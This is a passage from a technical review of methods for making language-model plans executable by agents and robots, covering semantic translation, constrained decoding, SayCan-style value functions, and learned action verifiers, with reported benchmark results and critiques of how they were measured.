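Translation contributed most for both models. For GPT-3, translating each step before writing the next mattered almost as much as translating at all. The choice of translation model made little difference as long as it embedded whole phrases. Averaging the embeddings of single words instead reduced executability to about 47% for both models. The researchers did not have people rate these reduced versions of the method, so the experiment cannot show which part of it lowered correctness.

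### Why translated plans were judged less correct

Huang and colleagues read the translated plans and found two main sources of error. One was compound instructions, such as "brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste", which describe several actions but can be translated into only one. The other was early stopping, where the plan ended because no admissible action was similar enough to the generated phrase.

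Translated plans could be wrong even when every action in them was in VirtualHome's interface. The interface contributed to these errors. Its actions include "wash", "scrub" and "rinse", but not "brush". For the task "brush teeth", the translated plan was to find the toothbrush, turn to it, point at it and wash it. For "wash teeth", GPT-3's free text had ten steps and included the toothpaste and a final rinse, but the translated plan ended at the sixth step, "grab toothbrush". A plan for breakfast took bread from the freezer, plugged in the toaster, put the bread on a plate and then switched on the empty toaster.

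Part of the fall may therefore reflect the limits of VirtualHome rather than mistakes in the translation. Untranslated plans could use any words, so raters could accept "brush teeth with toothbrush" as a step. The human-written programs had the same limits as the translated plans and scored only four points higher than translated GPT-3.

In *PLASMA*, Brahman, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2023) had different people rate plans for the same 88 tasks. These raters accepted 66.66% of the human-written plans, close to the earlier figure for human plans, but only 18.33% of the plans from the translated GPT-3 system. Stricter rating cannot explain the gap, because it would have lowered the score of the human plans too. The GPT-3 plans may have been different, since their average overlap with human programs was 19.10%, compared with 24.09% in the original study. Whatever the cause, 66.13% is not a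 dependable estimate of how often such a system gets a task right.

Brahman and colleagues also showed that executability and correctness can rise together. They trained an 11-billion-parameter model on about 4,000 human-labelled examples and translated its steps in the same way. Its plans ran 76.38% of the time, about as often as GPT-3's translated plans, but raters judged 41.38% of them correct. They then added a second model, trained to recognise whether a step makes sense after the previous ones. The system generated ten candidates for each next step, scored them with both models and kept the five best partial plans. Executability rose to 94.18% and correctness to 43.68%. Checking each step in context thus produced most of the improvement in executability, while most of the improvement in correctness came from training on the task.

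### Similar meaning does not make an action possible

Semantic translation makes every step admissible, so the parser can't reject a translated plan. Yet 21% of the translated Codex plans and 27% of the translated GPT-3 plans still failed. These failures must have come from the state of the home, such as a closed door or an occupied hand.

The score could not have prevented these failures because it does not depend on the current state. The translation model embeds "grab milk from fridge" once, before any task begins, and the embedding is the same whether the fridge is open or shut. The planning model can account for the state only through the steps already in its prompt. If those steps include "open fridge", the model may well continue as though the door were open, but nothing confirms that it is. Value functions and precondition checkers do depend on the current state, and the SayCan paper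 later compared value functions with this kind of translation on a real robot.

Gramopadhye and Szafir (2022), in *Generating Executable Action Plans with Environmentally-Aware Language Models*, extended the method by giving it a list of the objects in the home and their locations. Their system makes three changes:

- It chooses an example whose home resembles the current one as well as one whose task name is similar. A plan for cleaning with a mop is a poor example for a home that contains only a rag.
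- It matches each object name in a step to an object that is really there, and favours objects related to those already in the plan.
- When several objects share a name, it favours the one nearest to the agent's last position and penalises repeated actions on the same object. In one of its plans, the agent opens three different curtains instead of returning to the first.

The abstract reports "a 310% improvement in executability and a 147% improvement in correctness over prior work", but these percentages are the new scores divided by the earlier ones. Executability was 50.8% compared with 16.4%, an increase of 210%, and correctness was 49.0% compared with 33.3%, an increase of 47%.

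For the comparison, Gramopadhye and Szafir reran the original method. They used GPT2-large, which is far smaller than GPT-3, as the planning model and assigned each object name to a random object of that name. They also measured both properties differently. Executability was the share of a plan's steps that ran before the first failure, and correctness was the overlap between the changes the plan made to the home and those made by a human-written program. Neither score can therefore be compared with the 73.05% and 66.13% for GPT-3.

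The correctness score also appears to have a high floor. The smallest planning model tested wrote plans of about one step, which had almost nothing in common with the human programs, and still scored 33.4%, about the same as the original method's 33.3%. The new system improved on the original method, but the ratio of their scores is a poor measure of the improvement when a nearly empty plan scores about a third.

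Matching names to real objects produced most of the gain in executability, raising it from 16.4% to 43.9% on its own. Larger planning models did worse than medium-sized ones, partly because they wrote compound phrases such as "grab a shampoo bottle and get in the shower", which matched no single action. The system used the states of objects only when choosing the example, so it did not check, for instance, whether a fridge was open before selecting a grab action.

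### Blocking invalid text during generation

Semantic translation repairs text after the model has written it. Constrained decoding acts earlier, while the model is choosing each token. It sets the probability of every token that cannot lead to a valid output to zero, and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. If *V*(*s*) is the set of tokens allowed after the text *s*, the new probability of an allowed token *t* is

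*q*(*t* | *s*) = *p*(*t* | *s*) / *Z*(*s*), where *Z*(*s*) is the total probability of all the tokens in *V*(*s*).

Programmers call this *masking*. For tool calls, valid output is usually defined by a *schema*, which lists the fields a call must contain and the type of value each field accepts. The call is normally written in JSON, a text format for data with named fields. With a schema for the milk task, once the model had written "grab", the mask could allow only the names of objects in the home.

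Constrained decoding is now a standard feature of the software that runs language models. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) lists OpenAI's service and several open-source programs that include it. The slowdown is fairly small. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) measured a factor of 1.05 to 1.27 on one current system. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) explains that masking guarantees the right form for any output the model completes, but does not ensure that the model finishes or that the content is correct.

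Masking can also change which valid output the model is likely to choose. Suppose the agent is at the closed fridge and the interface accepts only "open fridge" and "grab milk from fridge". In this example, the probabilities are invented. Without masking, the model starts with "grab" 60% of the time and "open" 40% of the time. After "open", it always writes "fridge". After "grab", it writes "milk from fridge" 10% of the time and "handle" 90% of the time, as a first move towards opening the door, but the interface has no handles.

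| Output | Without masking | Valid outputs only, in the model's own proportions | With masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| grab handle (invalid) | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| grab milk from fridge | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| open fridge | 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.40 |

Both first words are allowed, so the mask does not change their probabilities. But after "grab", the mask permits only "milk". The model now generates "grab milk" 60% of the time, although it gave that action a probability of 6% without the mask, and the action fails because the door is shut.

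If we discarded the invalid outputs and kept the relative probabilities of the rest, "open fridge" would have a probability of 0.87. To reproduce this probability during generation, the system would have to weight each first word by the chance that the model then completes a valid output, which is 0.1 for "grab" and 1 for "open". *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) proves that ordinary masking gives the wrong proportions whenever these chances differ, and that this weighting corrects them exactly.

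*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives a mathematical example. A grammar accepts strings of five binary digits, but a string that starts with 0 can continue only with 0, which leaves 17 valid strings. If the model gives all strings equal probability, each valid string should have a probability of 1/17. With masking, the string of five zeros has a probability of 1/2, because the first digit is 0 half the time and masking then allows only 0s.

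Calculating the exact weights requires adding up the probabilities of every valid continuation, which is rarely practical for a language model. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model with the mask applied. The training rewards complete outputs, so the model can learn to avoid first words that lead to poor outputs.

### When constraints help accuracy and when they hurt it

The milk example contains a partial defence of masking. "Open fridge" was the right action, and its probability was 0.40 both with and without the mask. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove a general version of this. If the correct answer *Y* satisfies the constraint, and the prompt and any earlier reasoning stay the same, the probability of *Y* with masking is

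*P*(*Y*) / (*Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × … × *Z*ₙ)

where each *Z* is the total probability of the allowed tokens at one step along the way to *Y*. No *Z* can exceed 1, so masking never makes the correct answer less likely than it was in unrestricted text. What masking can do is turn invalid outputs into valid wrong ones. In the example, the 54% of outputs that the parser would have rejected all become attempts to grab the milk. A rejected action at least produces an error message.

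Experiments have produced conflicting results on how output formats affect accuracy. Most of them use mathematics or logic problems, which are easier to mark than plans. Lee and colleagues measured the effects of asking for a format and enforcing it separately. In six open models, asking for the format reduced accuracy by an average of 3.9 points, and enforcing it reduced accuracy by another 1.6. Three newer closed models showed no average loss when the researchers only asked for the format.

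Verma found the reverse pattern on school mathematics problems. Asking for JSON raised the accuracy of two models and lowered that of a third by 3.4 points. Enforcing JSON as well then lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. Nguyen and colleagues, who also kept the prompt the same, found that enforcement matched or improved accuracy across their models. Their largest gains, up to 17.4%, came from constraints that also restricted the content, for instance by requiring exactly four letters when the task was to join the last letters of four names. Limiting an agent to a list of the objects in the home would be a similar constraint.

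Differences in marking probably explain some of the disagreement. When an answer was not in the required format, Lee and colleagues looked for it elsewhere in the text or had another model judge it, whereas Nguyen and colleagues counted it as wrong. Enforcing the format cannot raise scores by fixing format errors that are not penalized. The stricter rule is closer to an agent's situation, because the environment does not search the agent's output for the intended action.

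Another reason is that a schema can prevent a model from reasoning before it answers. The proof assumes that the reasoning before the answer stays the same, but a model that must begin with a tool call may not write any. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) tested this on hard mathematics problems with GPT-4o-mini, now an old model. Requiring valid JSON of any kind lowered accuracy by 9 points, which could be due to chance. Forcing the model to answer through a function call cut its accuracy to 10%, because it filled in the arguments without working through the problem first.

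The remedy is to let the model reason freely and constrain only the final answer. Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy this way, either by reformatting the answer in a second pass or by having the model reason before answering. Nguyen and colleagues switched the constraint on after the reasoning, and their method added fewer than 15 tokens. Models that reason before they answer already do roughly this, so the large losses seen in small and older models may not occur in the strongest current ones, which none of these studies tested.

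### Tool calls that fit the schema and are wrong

Two other studies measured the form and content of small models' output separately. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) compared asking models for JSON with enforcing a schema. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five models on 14 tasks, such as extracting data from a receipt and calling functions. The table shows some of their results alongside those from Verma's tests of single function calls.

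| Test | Valid format, before → after enforcement (%) | Correct content, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ray, short reasoning tasks, three models under 3B | 61.5 → 100 | 19.7 → 11.0 |
| Ray, calendar calls, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 → 100 | 91.5 → 48.0 |
| Chavan, 14 tasks, Llama-3.2-1B | 78.6 → 100 | 77.1 → 98.6 |
| Verma, function calls, Qwen3-8B | 84.5 → 100 | 52.0 → 57.5 |
| Verma, function calls, Llama-3.1-8B | 100 → 100 | 55.5 → 55.5 |

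Enforcing the schema made every output in the table valid, but its effect on the correctness of the content ranged from a gain of 21.5 points to a loss of 43.5. It helped most when the model had the right content in the wrong form. For example, without enforcement, two of Chavan's models wrote the price on a receipt as text, such as "$4.98", where the schema required a number. With enforcement, they wrote numbers, and the values were correct.

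The calendar test shows the harm most clearly because there was no format problem to solve. Each request gave the length, time, date, topic and guest of a meeting, and the model had to copy them into a call. Ray found 104 wrong calls under the enforced schema, and in 102 of them only the duration was wrong. In one of these, a request for a 30-minute meeting became a valid call for 180 minutes. The schema required the duration to be a whole number of at least 1, so a calendar would have booked three hours.

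This result comes from one small model with one schema and doesn't generalise easily. On the short reasoning tasks, another of Ray's models became more accurate under enforcement, because its unconstrained JSON had been so poor. A working system would also lose less than the fall from 19.7% to 11.0% suggests, because many of the correct answers without enforcement were in malformed JSON that a program could not have used. The share of outputs that were both usable and correct fell only from 12.0% to 11.0%. But the share that were valid and wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%, so a system that checked only the format would have accepted far more wrong answers.

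A model can also leave out a call. Chavan asked for a web search followed by an email, and the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote only the search. The schema required at least one call, so the output was valid with or without the constraint. Another model produced both calls and received full marks, even though its email body was just "1. 2. 3. 4. 5.". The scoring checked only that the required arguments were present, so the content scores for these tasks are generous.

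Sometimes the right response is not to act. Verma included requests that none of the available functions suited. Qwen3-8B correctly made no call in 91.5% of these cases, but Mistral-7B did so in only 46.0%, even though its accuracy on ordinary calls was almost the same as Llama-3.1-8B's. Semantic translation uses a threshold and stops when nothing in the interface is close enough. A mask has no such threshold, so if the schema accepts only function calls, the model has to make one. The schema therefore needs an explicit option to decline.

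Checking only the format of a model's output does not prevent invalid actions in simulated homes. *LLM-Based Control for Simulated Physical Reasoning* (Demirhan and Zadrozny, 2026) describes a system that used GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini in the 2025 Embodied Agent Interface competition. When the output was not valid JSON or lacked a required field, the system asked the model to correct the structure. Well-formed outputs still named objects that were not in the home and actions that the simulator did not offer. A stricter schema could have excluded both, since the benchmark supplies complete lists of objects and actions. The paper also suggests replacing an invalid name with the closest valid one when there is only one plausible candidate, and asking the model again when there are several. The replacement applies semantic translation to single names, so it is less likely to change the meaning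 of a plan.

Even a schema that lists every real object would accept "grab milk from fridge" while the fridge is closed. To exclude that action, the system would have to rebuild the list of allowed actions after every step, based on the current state of the home. This requires knowing each action's preconditions and whether they hold.

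## Value functions that weight each action by its chance of success

A robot can learn not to reach for milk in a closed fridge without being given the rule that the door must be open. After enough attempts at a skill, a program can estimate from the camera image whether the next attempt will work. This estimate is a *value function*, which predicts future reward from the current state. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the value is the probability of success.

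*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) introduced SayCan, a robot system that combines a language model with value functions. The language model scores each skill as a next step, the value function estimates the skill's chance of success, and the robot carries out the skill with the highest product of the two. SayCan planned correctly for 84% of 101 kitchen instructions, compared with 67% when it used the language model's scores alone. Later systems apply value estimates to whole plans or to individual arm movements. All of these systems depend on estimates that can be badly wrong in situations unlike the training data.

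### How SayCan chooses the next skill

SayCan's action interface is a fixed list of skills with short descriptions, such as "pick up the sponge". The language model does not write the plan freely. SayCan computes the probability that the model gives to each description as the next line of the plan, so every option is admissible. The procedure has five steps:

1. Put the instruction in a prompt, after 17 examples of requests with finished plans.
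2. For every skill, compute the language model's probability for its description as the next step.
3. For every skill, estimate the probability that it would succeed from the current state.
4. Multiply the two numbers and execute the skill with the highest product.
5. Add that skill's description to the prompt and return to step 2, until the option "done" scores highest.

Let *i* be the instruction, *s* the current state and *ℓ* the description of a skill. SayCan selects the skill that maximises

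*p*(success | *s*, *ℓ*) × *p*(*ℓ* | *i*)

where the first factor comes from the value function and the second from the language model. The formula follows from two assumptions. The probability that a skill makes progress on the instruction is, in general,

*P*(progress) = *P*(success) × *P*(progress | success) + *P*(failure) × *P*(progress | failure)

Ahn and colleagues assume that a failed skill makes no progress, which removes the second term. They also assume that a successful skill makes progress with the probability that the language model assigns to its description, so *P*(progress | success) = *p*(*ℓ* | *i*). This leaves the product above.

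Neither assumption is strictly true. A failed grab can knock the milk over, which is worse than making no progress. The language model gives the probability of a skill's description as text, not the probability that the skill is useful. If a cola and a lemonade would satisfy a request equally well, the skills for the two drinks split the probability between them. Ahn and colleagues found that a misspelling in a skill's description, or "a" where "an" belongs, could distort its score.

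### One step of the milk task

Suppose the agent has walked to the closed fridge and must choose its next skill. The numbers are invented.

| Skill | Language model | Value function | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| grab milk from fridge | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.030 |
| open fridge | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.225 |
| walk to table | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |
| put milk on table | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.0004 |
| done | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.001 |

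The language model scores the grab higher than opening the fridge, but the grab has almost no chance of success while the door is closed, so the agent opens the fridge. Once the door is open, the value of the grab rises and SayCan can choose it next.

The result depends on how accurate the value function is. If it put the grab's chance of success above 0.375, the product would exceed 0.225 and the agent would try to grab the milk with the door closed. Multiplication also favours easy skills over necessary ones. If the robot could open the fridge only 30% of the time, the score for opening it would fall to 0.075. Walking to the table would then have the highest score, 0.095, and the agent would leave without the milk, even though opening the door is the right step.

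### Training and normalising the values

Ahn and colleagues trained the value functions by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Each attempt earned a reward of 1 if the robot carried out the command and 0 if it did not. The network takes a camera image, the skill's description and a possible movement, and outputs a number *Q* between 0 and 1. Training moves the estimate for each moment towards the estimate for the next, so information about the final result spreads backwards. If the robot usually succeeds once its hand has closed around a can, the position just above the can gains a high value too. The program values a skill in a given state by searching for the movement with the highest *Q* and using that number.

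Training took about 100 hours on 16 specialised chips, while 3,000 CPU workers collected episodes and another 3,000 computed the targets. The episodes ran in simulation, and a separate network made the images look more realistic.

The raw outputs were not usable as probabilities. For picking up objects, they were generally about 0.2 when the skill was impossible and 0.5 when it succeeded. The researchers therefore rescaled the raw value *v*:

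*p*(success) = (*v* − 0.2) / (0.5 − 0.2), limited to the range from 0 to 1

A raw value of 0.35 becomes 0.5, and anything from 0.5 upwards counts as certain success. They chose these limits empirically.

In the main experiments, picking up was the only skill with a learned value. The value of going somewhere was based on the distance to a known location. Putting something down always had a value of 1, because the researchers found that the language model correctly placed it after a pick-up. "Done" had a fixed value of 0.1, and a rule excluded skills the robot had already completed.

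Even for picking up, SayCan estimated the chance of success for one controller and used another to move the arm. The estimate, which the researchers rescaled by hand, was for a controller trained by reinforcement learning. The controller that moved the arm had learned by imitating 68,000 demonstrations by human operators and 12,000 successful robot runs, and the researchers used it because it succeeded more often.

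### Results on 101 instructions

The robot had wheels, one arm and a two-fingered gripper. It worked with 15 objects and 5 locations in an office kitchen and in a mock kitchen built to resemble it. The robot had learned its skills in the mock kitchen. The language model was PaLM, with 540 billion parameters. A plan counted as correct if two of three raters agreed that the chosen skills would fulfil the instruction. An execution counted as successful if two of three raters who watched the robot agreed that it had fulfilled the instruction.

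The table gives SayCan's results in the mock kitchen and the planning results of two simpler versions. One used only the language model's scores. The other used semantic translation, which matches the model's free text to skills by comparing their embeddings.

| Type of instruction | Number | SayCan, planned (%) | SayCan, executed (%) | No value functions, planned (%) | Embedding match, planned (%) |
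|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single skill | 15 | 100 | 100 | 73 | 87 |
| Varied nouns | 15 | 67 | 47 | 53 | 53 |
| Varied verbs | 15 | 100 | 93 | 87 | 93 |
| Steps spelled out | 15 | 93 | 87 | 93 | 100 |
| Dependent on the current state | 11 | 64 | 55 | 18 | 36 |
| Crowd-sourced requests | 15 | 87 | 87 | 67 | 80 |
| Many steps | 15 | 73 | 47 | 67 | 60 |
| All | 101 | 84 | 74 | 67 | 74 |

In the real kitchen, SayCan planned 81% of the instructions correctly and executed 60%, though totaling the results by instruction type gives slightly lower figures, about 79% and 58%. The move barely affected planning, but the robot's skills worked less well outside the place where it had learned them.

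The largest differences are in the instructions that depended on the current state. For example, the robot was told to put a can of cola on the far counter from several starting situations, including one where it already held the can. The percentages correspond to 7, 2 and 4 correct plans out of 11, so one plan changes a score by nine points. The results agree with what the method should do, but there are too few plans to measure the size of the effect well.

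SayCan planned 17 more instructions correctly than the version without value functions, and 12 of those were outside the state-dependent group. It planned ten more correctly than embedding match. That difference is less than two standard errors if we treat the two sets of results as independent samples, so the evidence that SayCan plans better than embedding match is only moderate.

The language model mattered more than the value functions. When the researchers bypassed it and gave the whole instruction directly to the robot's controller, the robot completed none of the tasks. Replacing PaLM with FLAN, a smaller language model, lowered SayCan's planning success from 84% to 70% and its execution success from 74% to 61%.

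### Where SayCan failed

Ahn and colleagues attribute 65% of the errors to the language model and 35% to the affordance estimates. Only 16 plans failed in the mock kitchen, so these shares are rough. Misjudged affordances caused most of the failures on state-dependent instructions, the group the value functions were supposed to help most.

On instructions with many steps, the usual failure was stopping too early. The language model scored "done" highest after the robot had brought only one of the two objects the person had asked for. This happened even though "done" has a fixed value of 0.1, which means it can beat a skill that is certain to succeed only if the language model gives it more than ten times the probability. The model also had trouble with negation, as in a request for a snack that isn't an apple. Asking it to write a short explanation before scoring the skills fixed some of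 these negation failures.

A correct plan can still fail if the robot performs the skills poorly. The researchers added drawer skills and tested them on 21 requests. SayCan planned all of them correctly, but the robot executed only 33%, often because it did not open the drawer wide enough or close it completely. Each new skill needs a controller, either a value function or a rule in its place, and usually an example in the prompt. It also adds computation, because the language model scores every skill at every step.

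SayCan adds a skill's description to the prompt whether or not the skill worked, so it has no good response when a skill fails despite a high value. If a can slips out of the gripper, the prompt still lists the pick-up, and the language model will probably favour delivering the can. Putting the can down always has a value of 1, so the scores may not stop the robot from carrying out the delivery without it. A later system, Inner Monologue, adds reports of success and failure to the prompt.

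### Estimating the success of a whole plan

SayCan evaluates only the next skill, but the easiest way to carry out one skill can make the following one impossible. *Text2Motion* addresses tasks such as using a hook to pull a block within reach. SayCan would score a grasp on the hook by whether the robot can pick the hook up, but the grasp also has to leave enough of the hook free to reach the block.

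Lin, Agia and colleagues (2023), in *Text2Motion*, therefore multiply the values along the whole sequence:

*P*(plan succeeds) ≈ *Q*₁(*s*₁, *a*₁) × *Q*₂(*s*₂, *a*₂) × … × *Q*ₙ(*s*ₙ, *a*ₙ)

Here *a* stands for the details of a movement, such as where to grasp the hook. A learned model predicts each state from the one before, and the planner adjusts all the details together to maximize the product. A long plan needs very reliable skills, because a plan of six skills that each succeed 90% of the time succeeds only 53% of the time.

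The language model first proposes several complete skill sequences. If none of them works in the predicted states, the model proposes several next skills, and the planner adds the one with the highest product of language-model score and value. The model then proposes complete sequences again, starting from the predicted new state.

Text2Motion also reduces the risk of stopping early. Before planning, the language model converts the instruction into a formal goal, such as two particular boxes being on a rack. The planner stops when a predicted state satisfies that goal, so it no longer needs a score for "stop". In a comparison of 120 runs, this raised the success rate by about 10%. But if the model writes the wrong goal, the planner will stop at the wrong state.

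Text2Motion succeeded in 82% of runs on six tabletop tasks, each tested in ten arrangements, compared with 13% for earlier language-based planners. On the first two tasks, Lin and colleagues' versions of SayCan and Inner Monologue completed 50% to 80% of the subgoals but finished the whole task in at most 20% of runs. The researchers chose tasks in which early choices restrict later ones, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary errands like those in SayCan's kitchen tests.

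The method needs more information than SayCan. It requires a list of the relevant objects and their positions, programs that can test every fact in the goal, and a model that can predict the effect of each skill. Each call to the language model took 2 to 10 seconds, and the planner had to optimise the movements many times. During execution, the method adjusts the remaining movements after every skill, but it does not plan a new sequence of skills when one fails.

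### Preferring shorter plans

An action can be feasible and relevant and still lead to a needlessly long plan. *SayCanPay* (Hazra, Zuidberg Dos Martires and De Raedt, 2023) therefore adds a payoff for how close an action brings the agent to the goal ("Pay"). It scores each action by multiplying this payoff by the language model's probability ("Say") and a feasibility estimate ("Can").

Small text models learn the Can and Pay estimates from expert plans instead of from a robot's attempts. For Pay, the last action in an expert plan has a target of 1, the one before it *δ*, the one before that *δ*², and so on, with *δ* between 0 and 1. Actions from unrelated plans have a target of 0. For Can, the model learns to pick the expert's next action from a set that also contains actions from other moments and other plans. A possible action that the expert did not take counts as wrong, so the Can score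 mixes feasibility with usefulness.

SayCanPay can also keep several partial plans at once, a method called *beam search*. At each step, it tries six candidate next actions for each of three plans and keeps the three best resulting plans. The next table shows how many of 100 plans reached the goal in BabyAI, a grid world where an agent unlocks doors and moves obstacles to fetch objects. The language model was Vicuna, with 13 billion parameters.

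| Search method | Say | Say × Can | Say × Can × Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plan at a time | 62 | 81 | 88 |
| Beam search | 72 | 94 | 94 |

With beam search, adding Pay did not increase the number of successful plans, but more of them were as short as the expert's. In a separate set of 100 tasks, the number of plans this short rose from 56 to 62.

Training required 400 expert plans for BabyAI and about 800 for each of the other tasks. The small models added almost no computing time, but beam search roughly doubled planning time, from about 17 to 35 seconds. SayCanPay generates its whole plan from a description of the starting state, so it gets no new information if an action fails.

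Hazra and colleagues also ran a test where the correct action was always among three candidates, so no plan could fail because the language model had omitted it. In VirtualHome, 64 of 100 plans succeeded, compared with 52 when the language model supplied the candidates. The learned scores evidently caused many of the remaining failures.

### Combining the scores token by token

A fixed list of skills becomes impractical when the robot can combine many objects and places. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Grounded Decoding*, apply the multiplication while the language model is writing. Each possible next token receives the score

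*p*(token | instruction, text so far) × *g*(text so far + token | *s*)

where *g* estimates whether the text fits the current state *s*. The model can then write any command, as long as the robot's controller accepts free text. The function *g* must be able to judge unfinished commands. It should give "pick up" a high score if the robot can pick up anything at all, and distinguish between objects only when the model reaches the object's name.

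Weighting by *g* is softer than the masking used in constrained decoding, because *g* lowers the probability of unsuitable tokens by varying amounts and depends on the state. It can also combine several requirements. In a box-packing task, the researchers multiplied an affordance score by scores for rules about hazardous objects and for a user's preferences. The success rate was 79%, compared with 11% for the language model alone.

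Grounded Decoding's main advantage over SayCan is that it processes far fewer tokens. In a direct comparison, the simplest version of Grounded Decoding succeeded in 50% of cases. Adding beam search raised this to 60% but took 4.3 times as many tokens as the simplest version. SayCan succeeded in 64% of cases but took 113.7 times as many tokens as the simplest version.

Huang, Xia and colleagues also tested a combination of the two methods on a kitchen robot. An object detector guided the language model while it wrote a short explanation, and SayCan then chose the skills. On requests that did not name the object, such as "bring me the fruit", the combined system planned 58% correctly, compared with 33% for SayCan alone. On requests that named the object, both systems planned 85% correctly. The improvement may come from both the explanation and the detector, since the standard SayCan had neither.

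No single function *g* works everywhere. The researchers used a different one for each environment, including value functions, object detectors and handwritten rules.

### Choosing among sampled movements

Many newer robots use a *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, which takes a camera image and an instruction and outputs movements directly. A VLA can produce different movements for the same input, so a system can sample several candidates, score them with a learned *verifier* and execute the one with the highest score. A learned verifier can accept a bad action, unlike the sound verifiers used in formal planning.

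*RoboMonkey* (Kwok, Agia and colleagues, 2025) samples five movements from OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, generates 16 candidates around them, and uses a verifier to choose one. The researchers trained the verifier on 20 million pairs of movements, labelling the one closer to a human operator's movement as better, so it estimates similarity to human behaviour rather than the probability of success.

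A real robot given instructions and objects that were not in the training data succeeded in 60% of attempts with the verifier and 35% without it, in 40 attempts each. In simulation, on tasks closer to the training data, the verifier raised the success rate by about 9 percentage points. Sampling and checking 16 candidates took about 0.65 seconds, compared with about 0.13 seconds for a single movement from OpenVLA. The researchers acknowledge that this may be too slow for tasks that need rapid control.

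A much smaller verifier can judge movements faster. In October 2026, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DIVER*, trained a network with about 66,000 parameters to distinguish successful runs from failed ones. Its input is the VLA's own internal representation of a movement. Let *ρ*⁺ and *ρ*⁻ be how often a combination of state *s* and movement *a* occurs in successful and failed runs. If the training data contain equal amounts of both, the ideal output is

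*f*(*s*, *a*) = *ρ*⁺(*s*, *a*) / (*ρ*⁺(*s*, *a*) + *ρ*⁻(*s*, *a*))

This is the probability that a run containing this movement succeeds, which makes it close in meaning to SayCan's value function.

Most moments in a run have little effect on whether it succeeds. An arm crossing empty space moves much the same way in successful and failed runs, but a small difference just before a grasp can decide the result. Park and colleagues therefore gave more weight in training to moments when the VLA's candidate movements differed from one another. In tests on a real robot arm, with four tasks and 96 attempts per method, the success rate was 58.3% without a verifier, 65.6% with a verifier trained using equal weights, and 71.9% with one trained using their weights.

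In RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, the verifier raised the success rate of a VLA called *π*₀.₅ from 43.1% to 54.7%. RoboMeter, a verifier based on a vision-language model, reached 50.1%. The small verifier took 0.001 seconds to judge the 16 candidates and RoboMeter took 0.743 seconds, not counting the time to generate them. Choosing a candidate at random gave 44.1%, so almost all of the improvement came from the verifier's choice.

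Some systems do without a verifier. *Verifier-free Test-Time Sampling for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) introduces MG-Select, which uses the VLA's own confidence to choose an action. KDPE, an older method, picks the candidate most typical of the sample. Park and colleagues compared both methods with their verifier on long tasks in LIBERO, another simulator, using a VLA called *π*₀. With a single sample, *π*₀ succeeded in 83.5% of attempts.

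| Method of choice | 4 candidates (%) | 8 (%) | 16 (%) | 32 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues' verifier | 84.0 | 86.3 | 87.5 | 89.3 |
| Model's own confidence (MG-Select) | 82.0 | 80.8 | 83.3 | 86.3 |
| Most typical candidate (KDPE) | 83.5 | 84.5 | 82.8 | 82.3 |

Selecting actions by the model's confidence worked poorly with fewer than 32 candidates. In RoboCasa, this method lowered the success rate of *π*₀ from 32.2% to 28.6% but raised that of *π*₀.₅ from 43.1% to 51.3%. A model can be confident in a movement that fails, so the method's success depends heavily on the model.

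No choice helps if every candidate is bad. In RoboCasa's navigation tasks, *π*₀ never succeeded, with or without any of these methods.

### Verifiers that reason about an action

The verifier in *VeriSpace* (2026) scores movements on whether they are spatially valid and whether they bring the task closer to completion. SayCan similarly separates whether an action is possible from whether it is useful.

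*Think Twice, Act Once* (2026) uses a vision-language model as its verifier. The verifier receives the instruction, the earlier actions, the current observation and the reasoning behind a proposed action, and generates its own reasoning followed by a yes or no verdict. The system collects several verdicts on each candidate, counts yes as 1 and no as 0, and executes the candidate with the highest average. With eight candidates and four verdicts each, the verifier would have to generate 32 verdicts before each action.

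The same procedure could work for an agent that uses websites or other software, since it does not require a physical robot. The candidate actions would be clicks, commands or tool calls. A delay of a few seconds matters less in a browser than on a moving arm. But collecting failed runs as training data is risky if the actions include sending messages or making payments. Success is also harder to label when a page accepts an order for the wrong item without showing an error.

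### When the estimate is wrong

A value function's output can be meaningless in situations unlike those in its training data. Hazra and colleagues measured this by testing SayCanPay on new colours, more objects and more rooms. The table shows how many of 100 plans made without beam search reached the goal. Flan-T5 is another language model, with 11 billion parameters.

| Task and language model | Situations | Say | Say × Can | Say × Can × Pay |
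|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks in bowls, Flan-T5 | familiar | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| Blocks in bowls, Flan-T5 | new | 94 | 26 | 18 |
| Blocks in bowls, Vicuna | familiar | 51 | 52 | 54 |
| Blocks in bowls, Vicuna | new | 30 | 10 | 6 |
| BabyAI, Flan-T5 | familiar | 0 | 30 | 36 |
| BabyAI, Flan-T5 | new | 1 | 28 | 28 |

On the block task, Flan-T5 handled new situations almost as well as familiar ones, but weighting its choices by the learned scores replaced good actions with worse ones. In BabyAI, the same kind of score remained useful. Results on familiar tasks did not predict this difference, so a system that multiplies a language model's scores by a learned value needs testing on the kinds of changes it will encounter in use.

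In Text2Motion, Lin and colleagues point out that the value for putting down a dish can be high by accident when the robot is not holding one, because that situation was not in the training data. They therefore train several value functions for each skill and reject the skill if the estimates differ too much. This does not detect cases where all the value functions make the same mistake.

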